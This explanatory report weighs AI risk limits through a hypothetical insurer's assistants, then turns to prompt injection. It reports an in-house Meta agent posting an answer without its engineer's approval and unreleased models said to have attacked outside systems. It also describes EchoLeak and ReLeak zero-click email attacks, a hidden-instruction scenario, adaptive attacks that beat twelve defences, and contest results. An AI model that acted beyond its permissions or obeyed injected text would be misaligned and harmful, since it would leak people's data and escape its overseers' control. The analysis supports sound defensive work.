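Neither regulator's figures cover disclosures, so the insurer would have to choose its own limit. Suppose it decides that nobody in its files should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disclosure each year. If the files cover 100,000 people and each of the year's 200 disclosures exposes one of them, the average chance is 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit. The limit must specify that it applies per person per year, because comparing it with the rate per answer, 1 in 1,000, would make the assistant appear to exceed it only 10 times over.

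A fixed limit protects each person no matter how much others would gain from the risk. But regulators have to choose the limit, and their choices vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit also gives nobody a reason to reduce a risk already below it. British law therefore requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

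In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the ALARP rule presumes that the company will adopt the measure, even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE has no formula for how much more, but its rule of thumb for nuclear sites is that costs up to three times the benefits can be reasonable when workers are at risk. For the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones.

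HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. The probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values preventing one death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, so the deaths contribute

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

The injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE considers a factor above ten unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

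Suppose the insurer could buy a second check that prevents 90% of the disclosures for £150,000 a year. It would prevent 180 disclosures a year, a benefit of £72,000. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but its cost is only 2.1 times the benefit, so an insurer that adopted the factor of three would have to buy it. With a factor of two, the cost would be just over the limit, but it would fall within the limit if each disclosure did £500 of harm instead of £400. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially if they are using the analysis to argue against a measure.

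HSE doesn't let a company use such an analysis to defend an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless an alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also disregards whether the company can afford the measure. By the same reasoning, expense would not justify the insurer dropping the login check on each look-up. Good practice for language models is less settled. For new technology, HSE advises following whatever good practice exists and then weighing each further measure against the risk.

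Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARP vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The complaint about vagueness has some merit in the insurer's case, where the answer depended on a factor that nobody can derive.

### Expected loss against benefit

The insurer could instead compare the assistant's total expected loss with its total benefit. The expected loss is 200 × £400, or £80,000 a year. If the assistant saves £500,000 a year in staff time, the risk is acceptable by this comparison.

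This test gives little weight to rare disasters. A disclosure might give a woman's new address to a violent former partner. Suppose one disclosure in 20,000 leads to a death. At 200 disclosures a year, that means one death a century. At HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death, this adds £67 to the average harm of a disclosure and about £13,400 to the yearly expected loss. The assistant still passes easily, although some directors would surely want to discuss it further.

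HSE's figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a life. According to HSE, in 2001, when the figure was about £1 million, an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. People who accept that trade for themselves have not agreed to let an insurer save money by putting somebody else at risk.

The insurer keeps the £500,000, while the people whose addresses leak bear most of the harm. Adding up gains and losses hides who gets which. HSE therefore applies different principles at different levels of risk. Fairness to the individual matters most above the upper limit, where normally no benefit makes the risk acceptable, and the balance of costs and benefits matters more below it.

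Benefits can also be hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis to set their limits. Maritime regulators were an exception. They used airlines' revenue as the measure of aviation's benefit, calculated the revenue per death, and applied that ratio to shipping. For AI, measuring benefit by revenue would leave out benefits such as scientific advances.

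### Comparison with the system being replaced

The insurer's claims handlers, who answered the same emails before it had the assistant, disclosed private details in one answer in 500, or 400 times a year. The assistant halves that number, so on this comparison the insurer should switch. US nuclear regulators made a similar comparison in 1983 between nuclear power and coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

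The comparison has to use absolute numbers. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The disclosure rate per answer can also mislead. If quick replies encourage customers to write twice as often, the assistant will answer 400,000 emails and make 400 disclosures, the same number as the claims handlers made.

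The old system may also be a poor standard. If a simple checklist would have cut the handlers' error rate by three-quarters, the insurer should compare the assistant with handlers who use the checklist. The two systems may also fail differently. Handlers make scattered mistakes, but an assistant that misreads one letter may misread every letter of that kind, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly.

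The assistant fails a fixed limit, needs another safeguard under ALARP with a factor of three, and passes the other two tests. HSE's framework applies the upper limit first, and below it the company weighs costs against the reduction in risk. With the second check in place, the assistant would still make 20 disclosures a year, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per person. That is twice the insurer's limit, so under this framework the insurer would have to reduce the risk further or stop using the assistant.

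Changing the design might be a better next step than adding another filter. ISO/IEC ranks design changes first, protective devices second and information for users last, because devices can fail and users may ignore instructions. The insurer could stop giving the assistant third parties' letters. The assistant would lose some useful context, but it could not disclose an address it had not received.

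### Why workers may face more risk than the public

HSE's upper limit allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public, but its broadly acceptable level is the same for both groups. Whether a difference in standards is fair depends partly on whether it is a difference in exposure or in risk, a distinction Persson (2008) makes in *Occupational and non-occupational health risks*. A worker wearing a respirator may breathe safely in much dustier air than a neighbour outside the factory and be in no greater danger. A standard that permits the worker more exposure may therefore protect both people equally, but one that permits more risk needs a moral defence.

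Consent is one possible defence, since workers choose their jobs, while the public limit is meant for people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. But consent is a weak defence if the worker does not know the risk or cannot realistically refuse it. When a manager introduces the staff assistant, a claims handler who agreed to handle claims has not necessarily agreed to let it search personnel files.

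Workers also benefit, through their wages. Hughes argues that employers typically cannot justify omitting expensive safety measures by paying workers more, even if the workers would prefer the money. In *Workplace Pollution*, Shrader-Frechette also gives reasons against using extra pay to justify greater danger, and examines 600,000 Americans who worked in government nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The argument from pay hardly applies to the insurer, since few employers pay staff more for using an AI assistant.

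Training and control are more promising reasons, but they only justify expecting less harm from the same tool. They don't justify accepting more harm. ISO/IEC notes that employers can often control risks at work, through training, procedures and protective equipment, better than anyone can in a home or a public place. The insurer can teach its staff to check answers and report errors. If it measures the failure rate after trained staff have checked the answers, and then accepts a higher rate because its staff are trained, it counts the training twice.

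Supervision also has to reduce risk in practice, and few of Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by crew or maintenance staff. Its guidance instead requires manufacturers to verify that people will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting on it in time.

The person harmed may be neither an employee nor a customer. For example, the other driver in a collision is in the insurer's files only because of the accident.

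| Reason to allow more risk | Employee using the staff assistant | Customer using the customer assistant | The other driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Partial, if the employee can refuse | Partial, if the insurer also offers a person to talk to | None |
| Benefit | Less routine work | Faster answers | Little or none |
| Training | Possible | Rarely possible | Irrelevant, since the driver does not use the tool |
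| Control | Can check an answer before using it | Can question an answer | May not know that the tool exists |

None of the four reasons applies to the other driver, whose position is closest to that of the public in HSE's scheme. It makes no difference to the driver whether a staff assistant or a customer assistant disclosed the address. The insurer should therefore base its standard on who could be harmed as well as who uses the tool.

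### Numerical limits for the most capable AI

The debate about numerical limits for AI concerns much larger harms, such as attacks with biological weapons. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which the severe risks of their frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) would be intolerable. The thresholds developers had published by then mostly described what a model can do.

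Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such a limit a capability threshold. A risk threshold instead limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid releasing a model if the release would raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds address harm directly, and developers can apply them consistently to different dangers. They also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

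*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could put such a limit into practice. The developer first states a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then work out which test results would indicate that much risk, and how strong the safeguards must be at that point. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, triggers a requirement for a specified level of security. The requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot meet it, it must pause development.

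Campos and colleagues, who work mostly at SaferAI, cite aviation as a model, but they describe one per billion flight hours as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The FAA's figure is for a single kind of system failure. The Concorde calculation began with a rate of severe accidents 1,000 times higher, so a limit of one in a billion on all AI catastrophes would be far stricter than the aviation figure.

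The main objection to setting a limit on risk is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues accept most of this objection. There are few past incidents to learn from, experts poorly understand why AI systems fail, and nobody has thought of some of the dangers. Companies know the most about their models, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate.

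One partial remedy is to divide a scenario into steps and ask different experts about each. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder for one assessor to steer the result, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If each of the five estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the calculated risk were 0.1%, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.0004% to 24%, and the company could not tell whether it was below a limit of 1%.

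Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds because developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Companies and regulators could improve the risk estimates by collecting data on near misses and small harms.

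They also argue that companies already make these judgements, since every release accepts some risk. This is a good answer to anyone who would avoid the question. A developer that picks a capability threshold without estimating risk has still decided how much danger to accept, but outsiders cannot see how much. The argument does not justify a strict numerical rule, however, because an explicit guess can still be inaccurate.

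Campos and colleagues want developers to commit to staying within their risk tolerance, although they acknowledge that linking test scores to real-world risk remains difficult. A company under commercial pressure cannot easily argue its way around this stricter rule. But if a risk estimate may be wrong by a factor of hundreds, the rule may stop a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. Until estimates improve, the more cautious use of them that Koessler and colleagues propose seems better supported, provided that someone outside the company can examine its reasoning.

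The insurer has a much easier problem because it can count disclosures and correct its estimate within months. A developer cannot learn how often catastrophes occur that way. Both papers conclude that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much of this risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues want regulators to decide through a democratic process.

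## Internal tools and the argument from contained leaks

The insurer might pay for proofs about its customer assistant and rely on mitigations for its staff assistant. The staff assistant's failures look less dangerous because it is an internal tool, used only by the organisation's own staff. At best, these failures are contained leaks, which are disclosures that reach only people inside the organisation and that the organisation can stop and repair.

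The argument for a lower standard has four premises:

1. The organisation knows who the users are and can hold them to account.
2. No outsider can write text that the tool reads.
3. Whatever the tool discloses stays inside the organisation.
4. The organisation can repair the harm.

The conclusion is that mitigations are enough for an internal tool, so nobody needs to prove anything about it.

Each premise reduces the risk in a different way. Accountable users are less likely to misuse the tool on purpose. If no outsider's text reaches the model, no outside attacker can choose its inputs, so a failure rate measured on ordinary questions should still apply later. Containment and repair reduce the harm from each failure.

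### Accountable users

Employees log in under their own names and can lose their jobs, so few of them will deliberately attack the company's assistant. Accountability does much less to prevent honest mistakes, such as those behind an incident at Meta in March 2026.

The Information reported that a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and that a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale, according to The Verge's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

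Meta replied that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the agent had only answered a question, as a person could have done, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the advice could have prevented the incident by making other checks.

A person could have given the same bad advice, and it is fair to compare a tool with the people who would otherwise do the work. But that comparison needs failure rates, and Meta gave none for its agent or its engineers in its reply. The Verge also pointed out that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it.

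Meta's reply also weakens the case for relying on accountable users. Everyone involved was an identifiable employee, and the answer carried a notice that a bot had written it, but the data still became visible. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that, according to an employee, other security issues contributed to the severity. If one engineer can open that much data by following bad advice once, the data probably needs better protection, such as a rule that a second person must approve any change to who can read it. Guaranteeing that the agent could not post without approval might have kept the wrong answer off the forum, but it would not have protected the data against bad advice from a person.

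It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a leak. Suppose a junior employee at the insurer hides an instruction in a shared document, telling the assistant to copy the department's salaries into the comments. The junior employee cannot open the salary file, so the instruction fails when their own assistant reads it. But when the head of department asks for a summary of the document, the assistant works with her permissions, and the log records her as the user. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) describes how an attacker who controls text that another person's model reads can influence what that model does. To trace such an attack, the insurer would have to log which documents the model read as well as who asked the question.

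Careful users can stop an attack that needs their help. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (June 2026) described a flaw that could let an attacker steal an employee's emails, security codes and files after the employee clicked once. The security firm Varonis called the flaw critical, but Microsoft rated it medium, partly because the employee had to click. Other attacks on Copilot have needed no click.

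### Text from outsiders

The best-known of these is EchoLeak, which the security startup Aim Security made public in June 2025. Goldman (2025) explains in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an outsider only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read the email, followed the instructions and searched internal files for sensitive data, which the attacker could then obtain. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past a prompt-injection classifier, a link filter and a list of approved web domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published it and said it had not affected any customers.

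A company's Copilot is an internal tool, since only employees can log in. But it reads their email, so any outsider who knows an employee's address can send it text.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more attacks on Copilot that began with an email and needed no click. The email could sit unopened in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot for something and Copilot retrieved it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Copilot already blocked images that carry data to outside servers, so that block evidently had a gap. A documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, also failed. Microsoft closed the three routes between September and November 2026.

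Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and thinks "too little progress has been made" since. Cato Networks, which employs the team and sells AI security products, knows of no real attack that used these routes. The demonstrations therefore show that outsiders can reach an internal tool, but not how often they do.

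Outsiders' text also reaches tools that have no access to email. The insurer's staff assistant searches company documents, including garage invoices, doctors' reports, solicitors' letters and job applicants' CVs, all written by outsiders and saved by employees. If a claims handler pastes two paragraphs of a customer's letter into a memo, that internal document now contains outside text. To test the premise, the insurer therefore has to trace who wrote the text, not just check where the file is stored. Information-flow control keeps this kind of record. The premise would hold for a narrower tool that searches only a staff handbook, if the personnel department writes every word of it.

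nccdavid, like David C of the NCSC, would deny the model anything that an attacker should not have. Applied strictly, this would prevent the staff assistant from searching claim files once it had read a claimant's letter. Few claims handlers would find such an assistant useful, so the insurer would probably have to let outside text in and limit what it can lead to.

### Leaks that leave and leaks that stay

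One way to limit the damage is to stop data from getting out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that this kind of theft is possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. If the insurer closes every automatic route out, an injected instruction cannot send Mrs Patel's record to a stranger, even if the model obeys it. The instruction could still make the assistant give a handler false information, such as the wrong bank account for a garage.

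Employees can also leak information. A handler who pastes the assistant's answer into a letter to a customer sends it outside the company, and blocking images or links won't prevent that. AI developers that test unreleased models internally face a further danger. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta that such models have got onto the internet and attacked other companies' systems.

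A leak can do harm even if it stays inside the company. In June 2026 Meta had to pause its Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded US employees' keystrokes, clicks and screens to train AI models, because anyone in the company could read the records. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the leak covered 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data. Quartz (2026) reported that, by one employee's account, the records also included personal tax and medical information.

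Faulty permissions caused the leak, not an AI model's answer, but an AI assistant that ignored permissions could expose the same records. Meta had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. One employee saw no evidence of malicious access but was "incensed" that the company had not locked the data down as promised. The month before, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition warning of unauthorised disclosures. Meta rated the leak SEV2, one level below the March incident, so it did not treat the leak as minor just because it stayed inside the company.

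Some information most needs to be kept from colleagues. Probably nothing happens if a stranger abroad learns that a claims handler has depression, but if her manager learns it a week before deciding on promotions, she may be passed over and never find out why. Customers have the same problem when somebody they know works for the insurer. A woman who has moved to escape a violent former partner is in danger if he works in the claims department and the staff assistant gives him her address.

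Salaries can leak even when every document has the right permissions. tianpan.co's blog post *Internal AI Tools vs. External AI Products* warns that an assistant can combine pay data with performance reviews and draw conclusions that nobody should be able to reach. Two totals may be enough to reveal a salary. Suppose a team of four has a yearly pay bill of £180,000, which rises to £231,000 when a fifth person joins. If nobody else's pay has changed, the newcomer earns £51,000. A manager may have good reason to see both totals, but the assistant could do the subtraction for anyone allowed to read them. Salaries revealed this way can cause resentment and resignations even if no outsider learns them.

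Legally privileged material includes a lawyer's confidential advice, which a court normally cannot force the client to reveal as long as it stays confidential. Suppose the insurer's lawyer thinks the insurer will probably lose a case, and the staff assistant includes that opinion in answers to 500 employees. The claimant's lawyers could argue that the advice is no longer confidential. They might fail, but the insurer would have to contest the argument. A handler who did not know where the opinion came from might also repeat it to the claimant.

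Banks maintain information barriers between departments because some information must not reach certain colleagues. For example, staff who advise a company on a secret takeover must keep it from the bank's traders, since a trader who buys shares because of it may be committing insider dealing. If a trader's AI assistant draws on the takeover documents, the barrier has failed as soon as the trader reads the answer. An assistant that refuses to discuss one particular company may reveal almost as much, so its search has to work as if the documents did not exist. An insurer that covers both drivers in a collision needs a similar barrier, because each driver's claims handler could exploit the other side's legal advice.

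Data-protection law can also apply to contained leaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts unauthorised access to personal data as a breach, even if the data never leaves the organisation. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) describes Meta's June leak as the kind of failure such rules exist to prevent.

Access controls on the staff assistant's search guard against much of this harm, and they are fairly easy to add where the permissions already exist. They would not prevent a leak like Meta's, where the permissions were wrong, or stop the assistant from drawing conclusions from documents the employee is allowed to read.

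### Whether the harm can be repaired

To repair a leak, an organisation has to notice it, stop it and undo its effects. In March, Meta stopped the exposure within about two hours. The June leak took longer to stop. Outlook Business (2026) reported that Meta discovered the problem on 18 June, but that its first fix failed to secure the data. On 22 June, Meta announced the pause of the programme, which had been running since April.

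An organisation that buys its assistant may also have to wait for the supplier to fix a flaw. Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all, which Aim's co-founder called very slow for a flaw of this kind. Companies that used Copilot could not have repaired the flaw themselves, and most would not have known about it.

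Whether the insurer can undo the effects depends on the kind of harm. It can cancel a wrong room booking within minutes and can usually recover an overpaid expense claim. It can withdraw an employee's access to a medical record, but the employee will still remember the diagnosis.

Meta said after both incidents that it had found no sign of misuse. The value of such a statement depends on the records behind it. A complete log can show that nobody opened a file, in which case there is nothing to undo, but an organisation that kept no log may have found no evidence of misuse simply because it had nowhere to look. An assistant's log also has to include its answers, since an employee can learn from them what a file contains without opening it.

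### The case for a stricter internal standard

tianpan.co's post argues that most teams have the standards backwards, and that internal tools often need more safety engineering than products for customers. One of its reasons is that internal errors go unnoticed. When a public chatbot gives a wrong answer, customers complain and journalists write about it. When an internal tool invents a financial figure, an employee may paste it into a paper for the board, and nobody checks it. A customer chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time loses customers, the post says, but an internal analysis tool with the same error rate corrupts decisions across the organisation.

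According to the post, broad permissions are the greatest danger. Internal tools often inherit all the permissions of the employee who uses them, whereas a customer-facing chatbot handles only the data of the customer using it. This is a good reason to give each internal tool its own narrow permissions, but internal tools don't always have broader permissions than external ones. The insurer's customer assistant can pay refunds, while its staff assistant can only search and answer questions.

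The post's evidence is also thin. It says that 88% of organisations reported security incidents with AI agents in the previous year and that most of these incidents did not come through customer-facing products, but it gives no breakdown to support the second claim.

The point about unnoticed errors does not depend on that figure. Suppose the staff assistant misreads a clause and tells handlers that a policy excludes slow leaks when it covers them. The handlers then wrongly reject 10 claims a week. If a complaint reveals the mistake after two weeks, 20 customers have lost out. If nobody notices it until an audit a year later, 520 have. The assistant's error rate is the same in both cases, but the harm is 26 times greater in the second. None of the affected customers used the tool themselves.

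The insurer could limit this harm by having an experienced reviewer check a random sample of decisions. If the department decides 500 claims a week and the reviewer checks 50, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 10 wrong rejections. Over three weeks the chance rises to about 96%, but by then 30 customers would have had claims wrongly rejected. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error, and a reviewer who asks the same assistant what the policy covers will probably miss it.

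In Meta's March incident, a wrong answer on an internal forum led to the exposure of user data, which supports the post's concern. An organisation that tests an internal tool only for leaks, and tolerates wrong answers because employees can correct them, would miss this danger.

An internal tool can therefore need a stricter accuracy standard than an external one when nobody independently checks the decisions its answers feed into, and when the people affected cannot tell that a model was involved. Since accuracy can rarely be proven, the stricter standard has to mean a lower tolerated error rate and regular checks on the resulting decisions.

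As a general rule, though, the view goes too far. A public tool's errors are easy to notice partly because they have already reached the public, and that is not a good reason to tolerate more of them. Many internal errors are also harmless. An employee who goes to the wrong meeting room, for example, will find out at once. The post accepts that employees can correct individual mistakes, and it recommends equivalent investment in both kinds of tool, directed at different risks.

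### When the argument holds

Even if all four premises are true, mitigations are enough only if the remaining failures do little harm in total.

Suppose the staff assistant gives 50,000 answers a year, and 3,000 tests without a failure have put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. It may fail 50 times a year. If each failure costs £20 of staff time, the total is £1,000, and a proof would be a waste of money. But if one of the 50 reveals a colleague's illness and does £30,000 of harm, the total is about £31,000, nearly all of it from one answer. An estimate based on typical failures would leave out most of that harm, so the organisation has to consider the worst thing the tool could disclose.

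The argument from contained leaks therefore holds for a particular safety property of an internal tool when all of these conditions are met:

1. The organisation can identify every user, and its logs show what each user asked, which documents the model read and what it answered.
2. The model reads no text by outsiders, or by employees with narrower permissions than the user, including text that somebody has copied into an internal document.
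3. The tool has no automatic route for sending data outside, and nothing it can retrieve would do lasting harm if any user read it or passed it on by mistake.
4. The organisation would notice a failure, including a wrong answer, in time to undo its effects.
5. Tests on realistic questions put an upper bound on the failure rate, and the person responsible accepts the harm that would follow at that rate, including the worst single case.

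A staff assistant that uses a handbook to answer questions about the office car park could meet all five. If the insurer lets the same assistant search claim files, it will read outsiders' letters and can retrieve medical reports, so the argument no longer holds, even though its users haven't changed.

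## External tools and the effect of deliberate attack

The insurer's customer assistant reads email from anyone who writes to the claims address, including people who want it to fail. Suppose tests show that it pays a wrong refund for one in 1,000 ordinary emails. A fraudster who works out which wording triggers the mistake can use that wording in every email, and his success rate may be close to 100%.

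A failure rate measured on ordinary emails averages over what customers happen to write, but an attacker searches for inputs that make the tool fail. If an attempt doesn't work, he can usually just send another email. Once an attack works, he can post it on a forum, where people who could never have found it themselves can copy it.

### How small chances add up

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

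1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be much lower or much higher. Suppose the assistant handles ten kinds of claim, and an injection works 10% of the time on one kind and never on the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one kind at random and makes all 100 attempts on it has only about a 10% chance of succeeding. Learning from earlier attempts raises the chance. If the attacker spends 50 attempts finding a wording that works 20% of the time, then uses it for the other 50, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%.

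Anthropic measured how attack success grew with repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 86% within ten attempts and nearly 100% within 200, so some test situations were probably much harder to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

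### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence and keeps revising based on the results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 defences. Some aim to stop prompt injection, and others aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The developers of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

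All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, automated this loop in three ways:

- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a text, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.
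- In the search attack, one model rewrites the best earlier attempts and another criticises the results.
- In the gradient attack, a program uses the target model's internal numbers to calculate which changes in wording would help.

| Defence | Approach | Attack | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | Above 95% |
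| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect malicious text | Search | Above 90% for each |
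| PIGuard | Detects malicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

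The successful attacks exploited gaps in each defence. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. Many attacks on the trained models imitated instructions from the system's developer. The detectors look for suspicious text, but the texts that got past them often read like routine company policy. A detector strict enough to catch those texts would also block many legitimate messages.

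The title of the paper introducing MELON describes MELON as a provable defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, MELON attributes that call to the outside text. An attacker who knew this could write an injection that did not trigger the malicious call during the second run.

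The team also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A company that tests its assistant only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it takes. They gave their attacks large computing budgets and let the search attack see the detectors' confidence scores, which the insurer would not show to a fraudster. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences was a design like CaMeL, which limits what a fooled model can do, so the results are not evidence against that approach.

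Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. In Google's tests of Gemini for *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, simple defences sharply reduced the success of basic attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

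Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest measured how persistent attackers have to be. The 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences the assistant had, but not its exact instructions or the name of its email tool. They could not see the assistant's answers, but the organisers told them which steps of each attack had worked.

In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, an average of about 1,270 each. Only about 3,000, or 0.8%, succeeded at every step, which meant that the email came up in the assistant's search, got past the defences and triggered the tool with the right address and content. Emails that evaded detection also tended to be worse at controlling the model. They triggered the tool about 4% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that the detectors caught.

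Abdelnabi and colleagues counted teams as well as attempts. The 0.8% could reassure a company, but it covers only attempts. The table shows results for the task of stealing a figure from another email when the model was GPT-4o-mini. The last column instead covers all four first-phase tasks and gives the average number of failed submissions before a team's first success.

| Defence | Teams that tried and succeeded | Failed submissions before first success |
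|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker, which reads the model's internal activity | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | Not reported |

The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks that had triggered the tool, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to get past it on this task succeeded. If an automated attempt cost a penny, 506 attempts would cost about £5. Attempts against a real company might be riskier, since the contest did not penalise failure and a company can block a sender after a few suspicious emails. But attackers can often subscribe to a widely used assistant, test attacks on their own account, and then send the victim only the one that works.

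The second phase gives some evidence that layered defences help. The organisers improved the detectors, added clearer instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No submission then beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Because the organisers made these changes together, nobody can tell which helped most. This phase was also smaller, with 90,916 submissions, and more submissions might have included a successful attack.

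The contest also provided evidence that attackers can reuse one another's work. The organisers replayed the collected attacks, unchanged, on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5, whose attack success rate on earlier agent benchmarks was at most 0.2%. The organisers then used a model to sort successful attacks into 12 families by technique and write 500 new attacks based on those families. Ten of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and an attacker may need only one success against a new model.

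### Current attack success rates

Newer models resist injection much better. The Decoder reported results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests. Attacks on the model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
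|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, for comparison | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |

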